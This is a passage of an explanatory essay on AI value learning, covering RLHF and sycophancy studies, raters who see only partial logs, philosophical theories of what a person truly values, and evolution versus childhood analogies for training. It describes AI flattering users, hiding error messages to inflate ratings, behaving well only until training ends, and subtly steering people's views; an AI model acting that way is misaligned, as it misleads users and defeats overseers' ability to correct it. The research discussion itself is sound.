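An assistant such as ChatGPT starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then train it on human ratings, usually by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, and a separate *reward model* learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard assumption as noisy rationality again, with scores in place of rewards. If people choose the more flattering of two answers 60% of the time, then with β = 1 its score must be about 0.4 higher than the other's, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4.

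The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. If flattering answers always scored 0.4 higher, a system trained only to maximise its score would always flatter everyone, even though people had chosen the less flattering answer 40% of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change the assistant and combine several reward signals, which weakens the effect in practice.

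### Flattering answers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call *sycophancy*.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests before its release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then and relied on the users' favorable response. In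 an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattering advice affects people. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had decided that every one of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

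In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat some participants' behaviour as justified and the others' as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people with the approving version felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. A company that trained its assistant on these ratings would therefore be rewarding it for answers that make people less willing to apologise.

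Some of the apologies may not have been due. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and the critical version was told to find fault whoever was to blame. There was also no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from unfair criticism instead of flattery. The other two experiments are better evidence of harm, because participants imagined themselves in quarrels where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects there were larger. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

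Newer models still flatter users. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 390 conversations that invited flattery and 110 in which the user deserved support. In the first set, the share of conversations in which a model flattered the user ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five models did so about half the time or more. Most models rarely withheld deserved support, but Grok 4.6, which flattered least, withheld it 26% of the time. When told to prioritise accuracy, all eight models withheld deserved support more often, with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rising from 1% to 26%.

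Warmth and flattery are therefore hard to separate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to be warmer, then asked each model the same questions with and without the user stating a mistaken belief. This let them count only the errors that the user's belief had caused. They found that training for warmth can make models both less accurate and more sycophantic.

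Flattery is an old problem in language models, but it doesn't seem to be getting much worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave more considerations for the user's view than against it, but any increase in this imbalance since 2024 was small and not statistically significant. In the same study, chatbots designed to be more flattering than any of these models still didn't polarise people's choices. People may feel more certain that they are right without always acting differently.

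### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who rate flattering advice can at least read all of it. When an assistant works on its own, the person rating it may see only a short report or a log. The father would be in this position if a system looked after his daughter and he rated it by the messages he received.

Lang and colleagues analyse this case mathematically. They assume that a rater sees some observations *o* and forms a belief B(s | o) about how likely each course of events *s* is. The rater then judges the observations by their expected worth,

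Σ B(s | o) · G(s),

where G(s) is what each course of events is really worth. Standard training treats this judgement as if it were G itself, so it favours whatever looks best to the rater.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because nobody knows to fix it. Trying openly is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. Not trying is also worth 0, and a rater who sees an empty log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, the log looks worth 0.1 × −6 = −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, and training will favour it. It stops looking better than trying openly only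 if the rater thinks that chance is at least 83%.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If successful installations normally produce no message, a suspicious rater may take the lack of one as a sign that the assistant did nothing. Training will then favour long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting proving how hard they worked last week, leaving no time to plan the next week.

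They call these failures *deceptive inflation*, in which the rater overestimates the result more than before and the system scores higher, and *overjustification*, in which the rater underestimates the result less but the true result is worse. They prove that if a system's behaviour is best by the ratings but not in reality, at least one of these failures must occur relative to behaviour that is best in reality but not by the ratings. The proof assumes that what happened completely determines what the rater sees. It also assumes, generously, that raters are noisily rational given their beliefs. It doesn't establish how large the failures will be.

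If engineers knew what raters believed, they could treat each rating as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. In the software example, they would know that a mild reaction to an empty log came from someone who thought the assistant probably hadn't tried. Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four toy cases where standard training had failed. It found the best action in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Some ambiguity can remain even when engineers know the rater's beliefs perfectly. A successful installation looks the same whether or not error-hiding was switched on, so the ratings determine only an average score for the two. A reward model could give success with error-hiding an enormous bonus and still fit every rating.

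People also don't have beliefs about every detail of what a computer does. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes representing a rater's beliefs by a few features that matter to them. It discusses a case where raters watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. The relevant feature would be whether the hand seemed to hold the ball. The theory shows how much ambiguity would remain given such a model of the rater, but someone still has to find out what raters notice and what they infer from it.

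### Better questions and later ratings

One remedy is to ask people for considered judgements instead of relying on what they click. Platforms already do a little of this, with surveys and "show less" buttons. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. But few people answer surveys, so ranking still depends mostly on engagement. Considered judgements can also miss things people care about. Readers may know they want fewer angry posts without knowing what an unfamiliar source could teach them, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that quick explanations of a preference are unreliable.

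Another remedy is to ask people for ratings after they know how things turned out. Real consequences can take a long time to appear, so *RLHS* (2025) simulates them. A person who asks for advice rates it only after seeing a simulation of what would follow. In three advice-giving tasks and in experiments with people, this training left users significantly better off than training on immediate ratings, and they remained highly satisfied. Some evidence also suggested that the improvement carried over to other tasks.

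This should help when the consequences are clear, such as when a recommended camera lacks a feature the buyer needed. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. People also have to judge the simulated outcome, which may hide what matters. Someone who doesn't apologise to a friend and gradually loses touch may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. And as Gilbert and Wilson found, people are good at making the best of what happens to them, so even bad advice can get a decent rating a year later.

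A system can also try to infer people's lasting interests without asking them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the Twitter audit, describe a recommender that Arpit Agarwal and colleagues designed in 2024. It uses the timing of people's return visits to estimate whether earlier recommendations served their deeper preferences. This makes sense in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, because the reflective self decides whether to visit and the impulsive self only prolongs the visit. But people also open apps out of habit, as the father does. Participants in the flattery experiments were more willing to return to the assistant that had told them they were right, so a system trained on return visits might learn to flatter too. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but the same objection applies if it measures satisfaction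 by whether people come back.

### When choices are a good guide

People's choices are usually some evidence of what is good for them. Twitter users welcomed ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones overall, and only the ranked political tweets were less welcome. On X, the accounts people followed and the posts they liked reflected their values. OpenAI still considers user feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

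Platforms may also be able to give people more of what they endorse without losing much engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, who moved posts hostile to political opponents further down people's Twitter feeds. People kept liking and sharing posts as much as before.

Ratings should be most reliable when people can check whether they got what they wanted. Someone who asks an assistant to repair a spreadsheet formula will soon find out whether the totals are right, however flattering the answer was. But a person who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister has no such check, and may give the highest rating to the answer that does the most damage.

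## Is there a fact about what a person really values?

When we call the father's phone habit a miss, or say that an AI system has learned someone's values wrongly, we assume that there is a fact about what the person values. Addiction is a harder test of that assumption. Suppose Nadia started taking an opioid painkiller after an operation two years ago. The pain has gone, but she craves the pills and wishes she didn't. On Sunday she throws out her supply and tells the AI assistant that runs her errands never to renew the prescription. On Wednesday night she tells it to renew the prescription at once.

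An assistant that always followed the latest instruction would comply. One that always followed the earlier instruction would refuse, but it would also keep buying oat milk after she stopped liking it. To treat the pills differently from the milk, the assistant needs a reason to think that Sunday's request is closer to what she really values. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what could make that true, and some doubt that anything does.

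### Desires about desires

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as Nadia's craving, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. He was most interested in which desires people want to be moved by. A therapist who treats addicts might want to feel a craving in order to understand his patients, but not want it to make him take the drug. Nadia doesn't want her craving to affect what she does, so Frankfurt would call her an unwilling addict. She has sided with one of her desires, and when she acts on the craving instead, she is moved by a desire that isn't fully her own. A willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt calls someone a wanton if they don't care which of their conflicting desires they act on.

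All three might ask for pills on the same night. An assistant guided by Frankfurt's distinction would refuse Nadia, help the willing addict, and have no basis for deciding how to respond to the wanton.

Frankfurt was mainly explaining free will. As an account of what people really value, his view has a gap, which Gary Watson pointed out in 1975. A second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't clear why it should outrank the first. Nadia may also wish that she were less hard on herself about the pills, and the series has no obvious end. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to one desire, but people can commit themselves to the wrong one. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a post from November 2025, Wentworth discusses gay men who have learned from their surroundings to be ashamed of their attraction to men. A man in that position might sincerely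 wish the attraction away. His desires would then have the same structure as Nadia's, yet many people would say that the attraction is his own and the shame is not. So if Nadia's craving is less her own than his attraction is, her wish to be rid of it can't be the only reason.

### What a wiser Nadia would want

According to idealising theories, a person's true values are those that an improved version of the person would have. In Richard Brandt's 1979 theory, a desire counts as rational if it survives the "cognitive psychotherapy" mentioned earlier, in which someone repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. But if drugs can sensitise the dopamine system for years, as Robinson and Berridge think, Nadia's craving might survive any amount of vivid thought about overdoses.

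Peter Railton's version, from 1986, avoids this problem. He asked what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of a person would want the *actual* person to want. In his example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, a fully informed Nadia could want the actual Nadia to be free of the craving, even if the informed Nadia still felt it. She would also know that stopping opioids suddenly is miserable and that people who relapse afterwards are more likely to overdose. An assistant guided by Railton might therefore follow neither of Nadia's instructions and instead help her see a doctor about reducing the dose gradually.

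David Lewis combined idealisation with second-order desires in 1989. On his theory, to value something is to desire to desire it, and something is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. He described a thoughtful addict who desires his euphoric daydreams but doesn't value them. An assistant guided by Lewis would refuse Nadia's order if she would still want to lose the craving after imagining both lives as fully as possible.

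In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI by proposing that a powerful AI system should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. An assistant that did this for Nadia alone would predict what the extrapolated Nadia would want and act on that. Nadia wishes she didn't have the craving, so the extrapolated Nadia presumably wouldn't have it.

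These theories explain how people can be wrong about their own values even if no values exist independently of anyone's attitudes. In the easy cases, the person is only missing a fact. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has been drawn to this kind of theory, imagines a man who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Nadia's case is harder because she may already know everything relevant about the pills, so an idealising theory has to resolve a conflict between her desires as well as correct any mistaken beliefs.

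### Which wiser Nadia?

David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single point of view could take in everything a fully informed person would have to know. To compare two lives, she would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives, such as that of a devout villager who has never imagined leaving, depend on not knowing the alternatives. Trying the lives one after another doesn't solve the problem, because each would affect how she saw the next. If Nadia lived through ten sober years and then ten years on the pills, she might judge them differently than if she had lived them in the opposite order.

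In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise. We trust someone with good eyesight to read a clock because good eyesight helps people see the time. But idealising theorists usually deny that there is any independent fact about value, so they can't say that being calm and informed helps Nadia find it. They need some other reason to trust a calm and informed Nadia over a drunk and ignorant one.

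Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right idealisation and finds problems with all of them.

- **Choose it without consulting the person**, for instance by giving her full information. Information doesn't settle conflicts between things she wants for their own sake. Suppose people who spend time in bliss machines regularly come to think that nothing matters more. The experience may have taught them something, or it may have corrupted them. A Nadia who knew exactly how the pills felt would raise the same question.
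- **Choose the one she actually favours.** She may be torn about this too. On Sunday she may trust calm reflection, and on Wednesday she may think that calm people have forgotten what craving is like. It is also unclear why her views about procedures should outrank her other desires, which is Watson's objection again.
- **Choose the one her idealised self would favour.** This is circular and far too easy to satisfy. Someone brainwashed into loving the pills might be very glad of the brainwashing.

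Any stopping point for this thinking also looks arbitrary. If ten copies of Nadia thinking for a thousand years would settle what she values, a hundred copies thinking for a million years would presumably settle it better.

Carlsmith thinks idealised versions of himself could disagree about much and still agree on some things. He doubts, for example, that many of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. If nearly every plausible version of Nadia wanted to be off the pills, it wouldn't matter which version she deferred to. Where the versions disagree, he thinks people have to choose, and that these choices partly create their values. An assistant that accepted this would tell Nadia what wiser versions of her would probably advise and leave the decision to her. It would still have to judge whether Wednesday night was a good time for her to decide.

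### A pattern in the reward signals

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a puzzle about how anyone could learn what they value for its own sake. A chess program can learn to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win. But if winning is its final goal, it has no further goal by which it could learn that winning was the wrong aim. Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that reward is evidence about values offers a possible solution, but it raises the question of what the reward is evidence of.

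Wentworth and Lorell answer this in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* with the example of a television showing a computer-generated object from many angles. The object doesn't exist, but viewers can discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there later, because "one object, seen from many angles" is a much shorter description of the pictures than a list of every pixel. In the same way, Wentworth and Lorell think, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes the reward signals in the person's brain. They accept that people's reward signals might not have such a pattern, in which case the sceptics would be right.

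Their account distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about those values. Someone who expects to enjoy ruthless power but then feels squeamish about hurting people would probably have felt squeamish all along, so only their beliefs have changed. Ageing or having a child can alter a person's rewards for years, which is better described as a change in values. One commenter raised the salt-starved rats, which seem to switch from hating salt to valuing it. Another replied that the rats' values never changed if the single value "keep salt at the right level" describes both periods more briefly than two separate values would.

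Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to half of a television screen turning blue. A viewer would conclude that the television was faulty, not that half of the object on the screen had become a blue square. An assistant that agreed with them would treat the reward from the pills as a fault and refuse to renew the prescription.

But compactness alone doesn't justify that. "Nadia values her family, her work and the pills" is about as short as "Nadia values her family and her work, and the pills produce a false signal", and both predict the same rewards. Viewers can recognize a broken television because they have seen working ones, but nobody has seen Nadia's values except through her reward signals. The planner-reward ambiguity therefore also arises inside the brain.

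It also matters how long the drug's effects last. In a comment on his 2025 post, Wentworth said that heroin can overwrite people's values, after which they have no particular reason, from their own point of view, to change them back. A single rush could still count as a fault, but Nadia has been taking the pills for two years. Her wish to stop suggests that her older values are still there, though the pills may be becoming part of the pattern too. If she failed to quit several times and decided that she had never really wanted to, that might be a real change, or it might be what Petersen calls *thinkful wishing*, in which people adjust their desires to fit the facts, as with sour grapes.

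Byrnes has a more basic objection, which fits his doubt that learning about one's values converges on anything. He thinks what Wentworth calls values are closer to what most people call desires, and that these shift with attention. Going to the gym appeals to someone while they think of it as keeping a resolution, but not when they think of the noise and the smell. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes treats the appeal of a thought as roughly a weighted sum of the appeal of its parts. Suppose the pills are worth +5 to Nadia, and the idea of being someone who takes them is worth −7. If she gives both her full attention, taking a pill scores −2, so she doesn't take one. If she gives the idea half as much attention on Wednesday night, the score is 5 − 3.5 = +1.5, and she asks for the pills. If she keeps thinking, new thoughts will bring their own weights, and the total may never settle.

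Byrnes also disagrees about the drug rush. Some people say a drug hijacks them, and others say they love it. He thinks the difference is whether they like the idea of *themselves* pursuing the drug, which may depend on what people around them think. Someone who dislikes that idea experiences the craving as an intrusion. Calling the craving a false signal would then reflect Nadia's self-image, not a discovery about her values. He gives the example of someone made sleepy by an allergy pill, who may blame the pill at first but may later give up on work and simply want to go to bed, even though the pill is still the cause.

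A reply in the same discussion was that people's world-models include themselves, so the brain can estimate separate values for the drug and for being someone who takes it. That seems right, but it makes Nadia's self-image one more part of the pattern, not a neutral standard for deciding which parts are faults. If Byrnes is right, an assistant that reminded Nadia on Wednesday of what she said on Sunday might well change her mind, but it would do so by redirecting her attention, not by uncovering what she had wanted all along.

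### Values that depend on the model

Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to look for true values inside people. To infer a person's values, an observer first has to decide what counts as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. One observer might model Nadia as a whole organism whose actions show what she wants, and so count the craving among her values. Another might model her as a planner with a malfunctioning body and treat the craving as an obstacle, like a broken leg. A third might see a series of selves who disagree with one another. Each model explains some of what she does, and in Steiner's view nothing makes any one of them the true model.

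AI researchers often describe misaligned systems as pursuing a proxy that has diverged from people's true values. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner instead compares different sets of inferred values with one another. On this view, an AI can still behave badly by modelling people in ways they would object to, or by settling disagreements between models in ways they wouldn't like. At least on Sunday, Nadia would object to being modelled as someone whose craving is just one of her values, so the assistant should refuse to renew the prescription. The assistant already needs some model of her to know what she objects to, and Steiner accepts this circularity.

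One critic replied that Steiner had shown only that values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. Another suggested that we can learn a lot about what humans want from how they evolved. Steiner answered that this works only for someone who has already interpreted what other evolved creatures want. The first objection is fair, since the lack of an agreed method doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. But anyone who thinks that one model of Nadia is the true one needs a reason that doesn't already assume which parts of her matter.

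Armstrong also thinks people lack consistent preferences, and he proposes that AI researchers construct some for them. His method would start from simple comparisons that people make in their own minds, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor", then weight and combine them. People's preferences about their own preferences would adjust the weights. Suppose Nadia's craving has a weight of 6 and her concern for her health a weight of 4. If her wish to be rid of the craving halves its weight to 3, the assistant refuses to renew the prescription. If the wish reduces the weight by only 30%, to 4.2, the craving still outweighs her concern for her health and the assistant renews it. Armstrong wants a result that is adequate rather than elegant and that avoids disasters however the designers settle such details. He also suggested that, if the result were safe, an AI might subtly steer people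 towards accepting it, because they would resent a machine telling them what they truly want. A commenter objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI even less.

### Do desires answer to what is good?

Good-based theories of desire rest on an old idea, called the *guise of the good*, that whatever people want seems good to them. Warren Quinn imagined a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees no point in it. Quinn thought the urge gives the man no reason to turn on a radio. If Nadia's craving were like this, an assistant could ignore it, but on Wednesday night the relief probably does seem good to her. If desires resemble perceptions, as Stampe and Oddie hold, her craving may be like an optical illusion, as when a straight stick in water looks bent even to people who know it is straight.

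This explains how Nadia can know better and still feel the pull. If some things really are good, it also provides the independent fact that idealising theorists lack, and an assistant would try to find out what is good for her. But what is good for Nadia may not be what she values, and an assistant confident that it knew what was good for her might override both of her instructions. *The Primacy of the Passions* rejects the comparison with perception and argues that reflection constitutes value by imposing order on desires. Sunday's decision might then have more authority because reflection had helped make it what she values, not because she saw more clearly that day.

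Evolution raises a further doubt. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused this belief. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Sharon Street, for example, argued that natural selection shaped our values by favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct.

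Nadia's craving is easy to debunk, because the drug would have caused it whether or not the pills were good for her. But her wish to stop may come from fear of death, love of her family and concern for her reputation, all of which evolution presumably shaped. An argument that discredited everything she wants would leave an assistant with nothing to guide it. Dale and Saad point out that it can be reasonable to reject such a sweeping argument instead of giving up so many beliefs. Narrower debunking arguments, such as those against favouritism towards one's own group, are more plausible.

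Idealising theories seem safe from debunking because they don't depend on our tracking values that exist independently of us. Dale and Saad argue that they aren't completely safe, because a better-informed person might give up a value after learning where it came from. If Nadia learned that her shame about the pills was mostly fear of the neighbours, she might lose the shame but still want to quit for her children's sake. An assistant trying to predict what a wiser Nadia would want would have to account for such changes.

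Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little in response to such arguments, because people can correct that mistake later but may not survive too much change. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. In Nadia's case, a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense would probably all suggest that she see a doctor. If they couldn't agree about the prescription, the parliament would not renew it. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this approach is less attractive where doing nothing is dangerous, as in highway driving. Not renewing the prescription may also be dangerous if it leads to sudden withdrawal.

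### What a good assistant would do

Some economists ignore choices made under addiction when they measure welfare, and an engineer might try to avoid these disputes by telling the assistant to do the same. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that any such filter relies on ideas about what is good or bad for people, which aren't contained in their preferences. The designer has to decide why Nadia's craving counts as an addiction when her love of her children doesn't.

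In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. They accept that an AI could sometimes aim at what a person would want if better informed. But when an addictive environment changes someone's preferences, the new ones needn't be any more informed or rational than the old ones, so the AI can't use that standard to decide which to serve. They propose that an AI should follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. It helps people make hard choices without deciding for them, and gives their values priority over passing requests. It also doesn't manipulate those values, and it may refuse to harm others.

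Such an assistant might remind Nadia of what she said on Sunday, ask what has changed and offer to contact her doctor. A good pharmacist could do much the same without a theory of what Nadia really values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI companies already train systems roughly in this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would want it themselves. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues instead that this training doesn't instil principled norms, because raters, who are rarely experts in ethics, often reward confidence and neat formatting. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further, claiming that systems built by optimisation can imitate norms but can't be governed by them, and that the imitation fails under pressure and in unfamiliar situations. But people also break norms under pressure, so such failures don't by themselves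 show that a system was only imitating.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) warns that people with bad values may negotiate bad norms. If everyone consulted thought addicts deserved contempt, the agreed norms might be cruel to Nadia. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that the results may depend on whether a community has the means to deliberate well. Norms also differ between roles. Li contrasts nurses, whose training may stress advocacy and care for the whole patient, with physicians, who may focus more on diagnosis and treatment.

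What the assistant should do on Wednesday may therefore depend on what Nadia hired it for. If it only runs errands, the norms of the role might allow it to renew the prescription after warning her. If she set it up on Sunday to help her quit, refusing is part of its job. But she could dismiss it on Wednesday and hire another that only runs errands. The norms could require her to wait a week before switching, much as some gambling sites make customers wait before lifting their self-imposed limits. Whoever set that rule would need a reason to trust the Nadia who wants to quit over the one who wants the pills.

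## Does human value formation tell us how AI systems acquire values?

Even if everyone agreed on how Nadia's assistant should treat her, its developers would still have to make it behave that way. They can't install motives directly, so they train a neural network, adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in the situations they give it, and then rely on it to behave well in others. People are the best-studied minds that acquired values without anyone designing them, so researchers look to them for clues about how a trained network will behave in new situations. Their conclusions depend on which part of human value formation they compare with training.

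### Two analogies

The *evolution analogy* compares training with natural selection.

1. Natural selection favoured whichever genes left the most copies of themselves.
2. It nevertheless produced people who want sweetness, sex and much else, and who hardly ever care how many copies of their genes they leave.
3. Training resembles natural selection, because it also keeps whatever gets good results and doesn't choose the motives behind them.
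4. So training may produce AI systems with goals that nobody intended.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave this argument a technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They pointed out that training can produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal can differ from the one training selects for. In the worst case, the system understands that it is in training and behaves well only until training ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely heavily on the analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A taste for sugar led our ancestors to ripe fruit and later led people to invent sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Hardly anyone could have predicted sucralose from knowing what natural selection favours. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the goals of a very powerful AI will be just as hard to foresee, and that the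 AI would kill everyone in pursuing them.

The *lifetime-learning analogy* compares training with growing up.

1. Genes give a child reward circuits and a brain that learns, but can't specify most of the things the child will come to care about.
2. Most children nevertheless come to care about other people.
3. Training resembles childhood, because it also shapes a learning network through experience and reward.
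4. So training might produce AI systems that care about people.

In *Humans Provide an Untapped Wealth of Evidence About Alignment* (2022), Turner and Pope argued that anyone who cares about something in the real world is an example of how a learning process can produce such caring, and that AI researchers had neglected these examples.

The two conclusions are compatible. A father's devotion to his adopted daughter is a misfire by the standard of copying genes, but it is encouraging evidence that a learning process can produce devotion. Childhood shows that reward and experience can attach a learner to real people. But because nobody designed childhood to make people kind, it doesn't show that an engineer can choose what a learner becomes attached to.

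### Is training like natural selection?

Pope argued in 2023 that natural selection is a poor guide to AI training, because training repeatedly changes the network that people will go on to use, while selection acts on genomes, which people get at conception. If a child comes to love sugar too much, selection can't correct that child and can only leave a slightly different mix of genes in the next generation. Selection is like an engineer who chooses a learning program and a reward function, then leaves and never sees what the program learns.

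Pope had a related objection to the usual example of ice cream. A modern child's brain learns in the modern world. The child eats ice cream, the reward circuits respond, and the child comes to like it. So modern people are not like an AI system that has left training, even though they may seem like ancestral people in a new environment. Pope thinks the lesson for engineers is simply not to reward behaviour they don't want.

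Carlsmith adds that natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model, by contrast, learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean early on from human writing. It could understand these words without caring about being honest or helpful, like Ngo's alien, but training can at least build on concepts the model already has.

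These are real differences, but frequent correction helps only if the engineer can see what needs correcting. A network that has learned only to look helpful may behave just like a helpful one in every training situation. More rewards then can't favour the helpful one, just as more labels couldn't rule out the wrong idea of a bridge. The ice cream objection has a similar limit, because engineers have to choose a reward function before they know every situation in which it will apply. Reward circuits that respond to sugar were useful when sugar was scarce, and are less useful now that it is plentiful. Engineers can change a reward function once they notice a problem, but they can't inspect each of the millions of answers that a program grades for them.

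Some researchers deny that natural selection failed. Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that humans are a great success by the standard of copying genes, since eight billion of us are alive. But in more than half of countries, women now have too few children on average to keep the population steady, partly because contraception lets people have sex without having children. As Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, the desire for sex served reproduction well until people could separate the two.

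Some researchers fear a sudden jump in AI ability, after which motives that had worked well enough would stop working. Human abilities did jump, without much change in our genes. *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes that jump to culture. Each generation had lost most of what it learned, until people became able to pass it on. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so Pope expects no similar jump from starting to pass on knowledge. He allows that AI systems might still improve very quickly by doing AI research themselves.

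### Is training like childhood?

Pope thinks developers should copy the way people form values as closely as they can. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he compared this to reproducing an old painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but copying the painting by hand may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint, which nobody thought to record. Nobody can list everything people value, so repeating the process that produced their values might reproduce what a list would miss.

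He also thinks brains and language models already learn in similar ways. Both get most of their abilities from predicting what comes next, in the senses or in text, and a smaller amount of reward then steers those abilities. But similar learning methods can produce very different motives if the rewards respond to different things. If Byrnes is right about the brain, a child has innate circuits that make other people's happiness rewarding. A language model's rewards come from things like ratings and tests of whether its code runs.

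Childhood also doesn't make everyone kind. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 1.2% of adults have psychopathy by the strictest common measure. In twin studies, genes account for a good part of the variation in callousness. An ordinary upbringing may therefore make most children kind only because they start with suitable drives.

Children depend on other people for years, have bodies like everyone else's, and play with others who can hit back or refuse to share. AI systems have none of this, and a company can run thousands of copies of one at once. Nobody has ever grown up to be vastly more capable than the rest of humanity, so we can't learn from human history whether kindness learned among equals would survive such an advantage, though the record of absolute rulers isn't encouraging.

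### Characters learned from human writing

Language models learn from text by people who had bodies, parents and playmates, so they might pick up some of the values those experiences produced without having the experiences themselves. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model first learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional people and the robots of science fiction. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. A longer statement of the proposal, *The persona selection model*, compares the network to an actor or an author.

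If so, neither analogy describes language models very well, because natural selection had no ready-made characters to choose from and no child starts out able to imitate everyone. The model also suggests a different way to predict the effects of training, by asking what sort of character would show the behavior in the training examples.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts that this theory explains why AI systems have been fairly easy to make helpful and harmless. Human writing already contains helpful and harmless characters, so a few dozen examples might be enough to pick them out. But the post calls the theory incomplete and doubts that it will describe future systems. One problem is that the training text contains no real superintelligence that treats people well. A commenter replied that developers could still shape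 a model's values in advance, and that those values could persist as the model became more capable. Another answered that on this theory only the character has values, and the network has none. Good behaviour by the Assistant would then be reassuring only while the network kept playing that character.

### Does a trained system want its reward?

Some researchers worry that a system trained with rewards will end up wanting reward itself. Turner argued against assuming this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In a simple kind of reinforcement learning, a program takes an action *a* in a situation *s*, and the training process then changes the program's settings θ by

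Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

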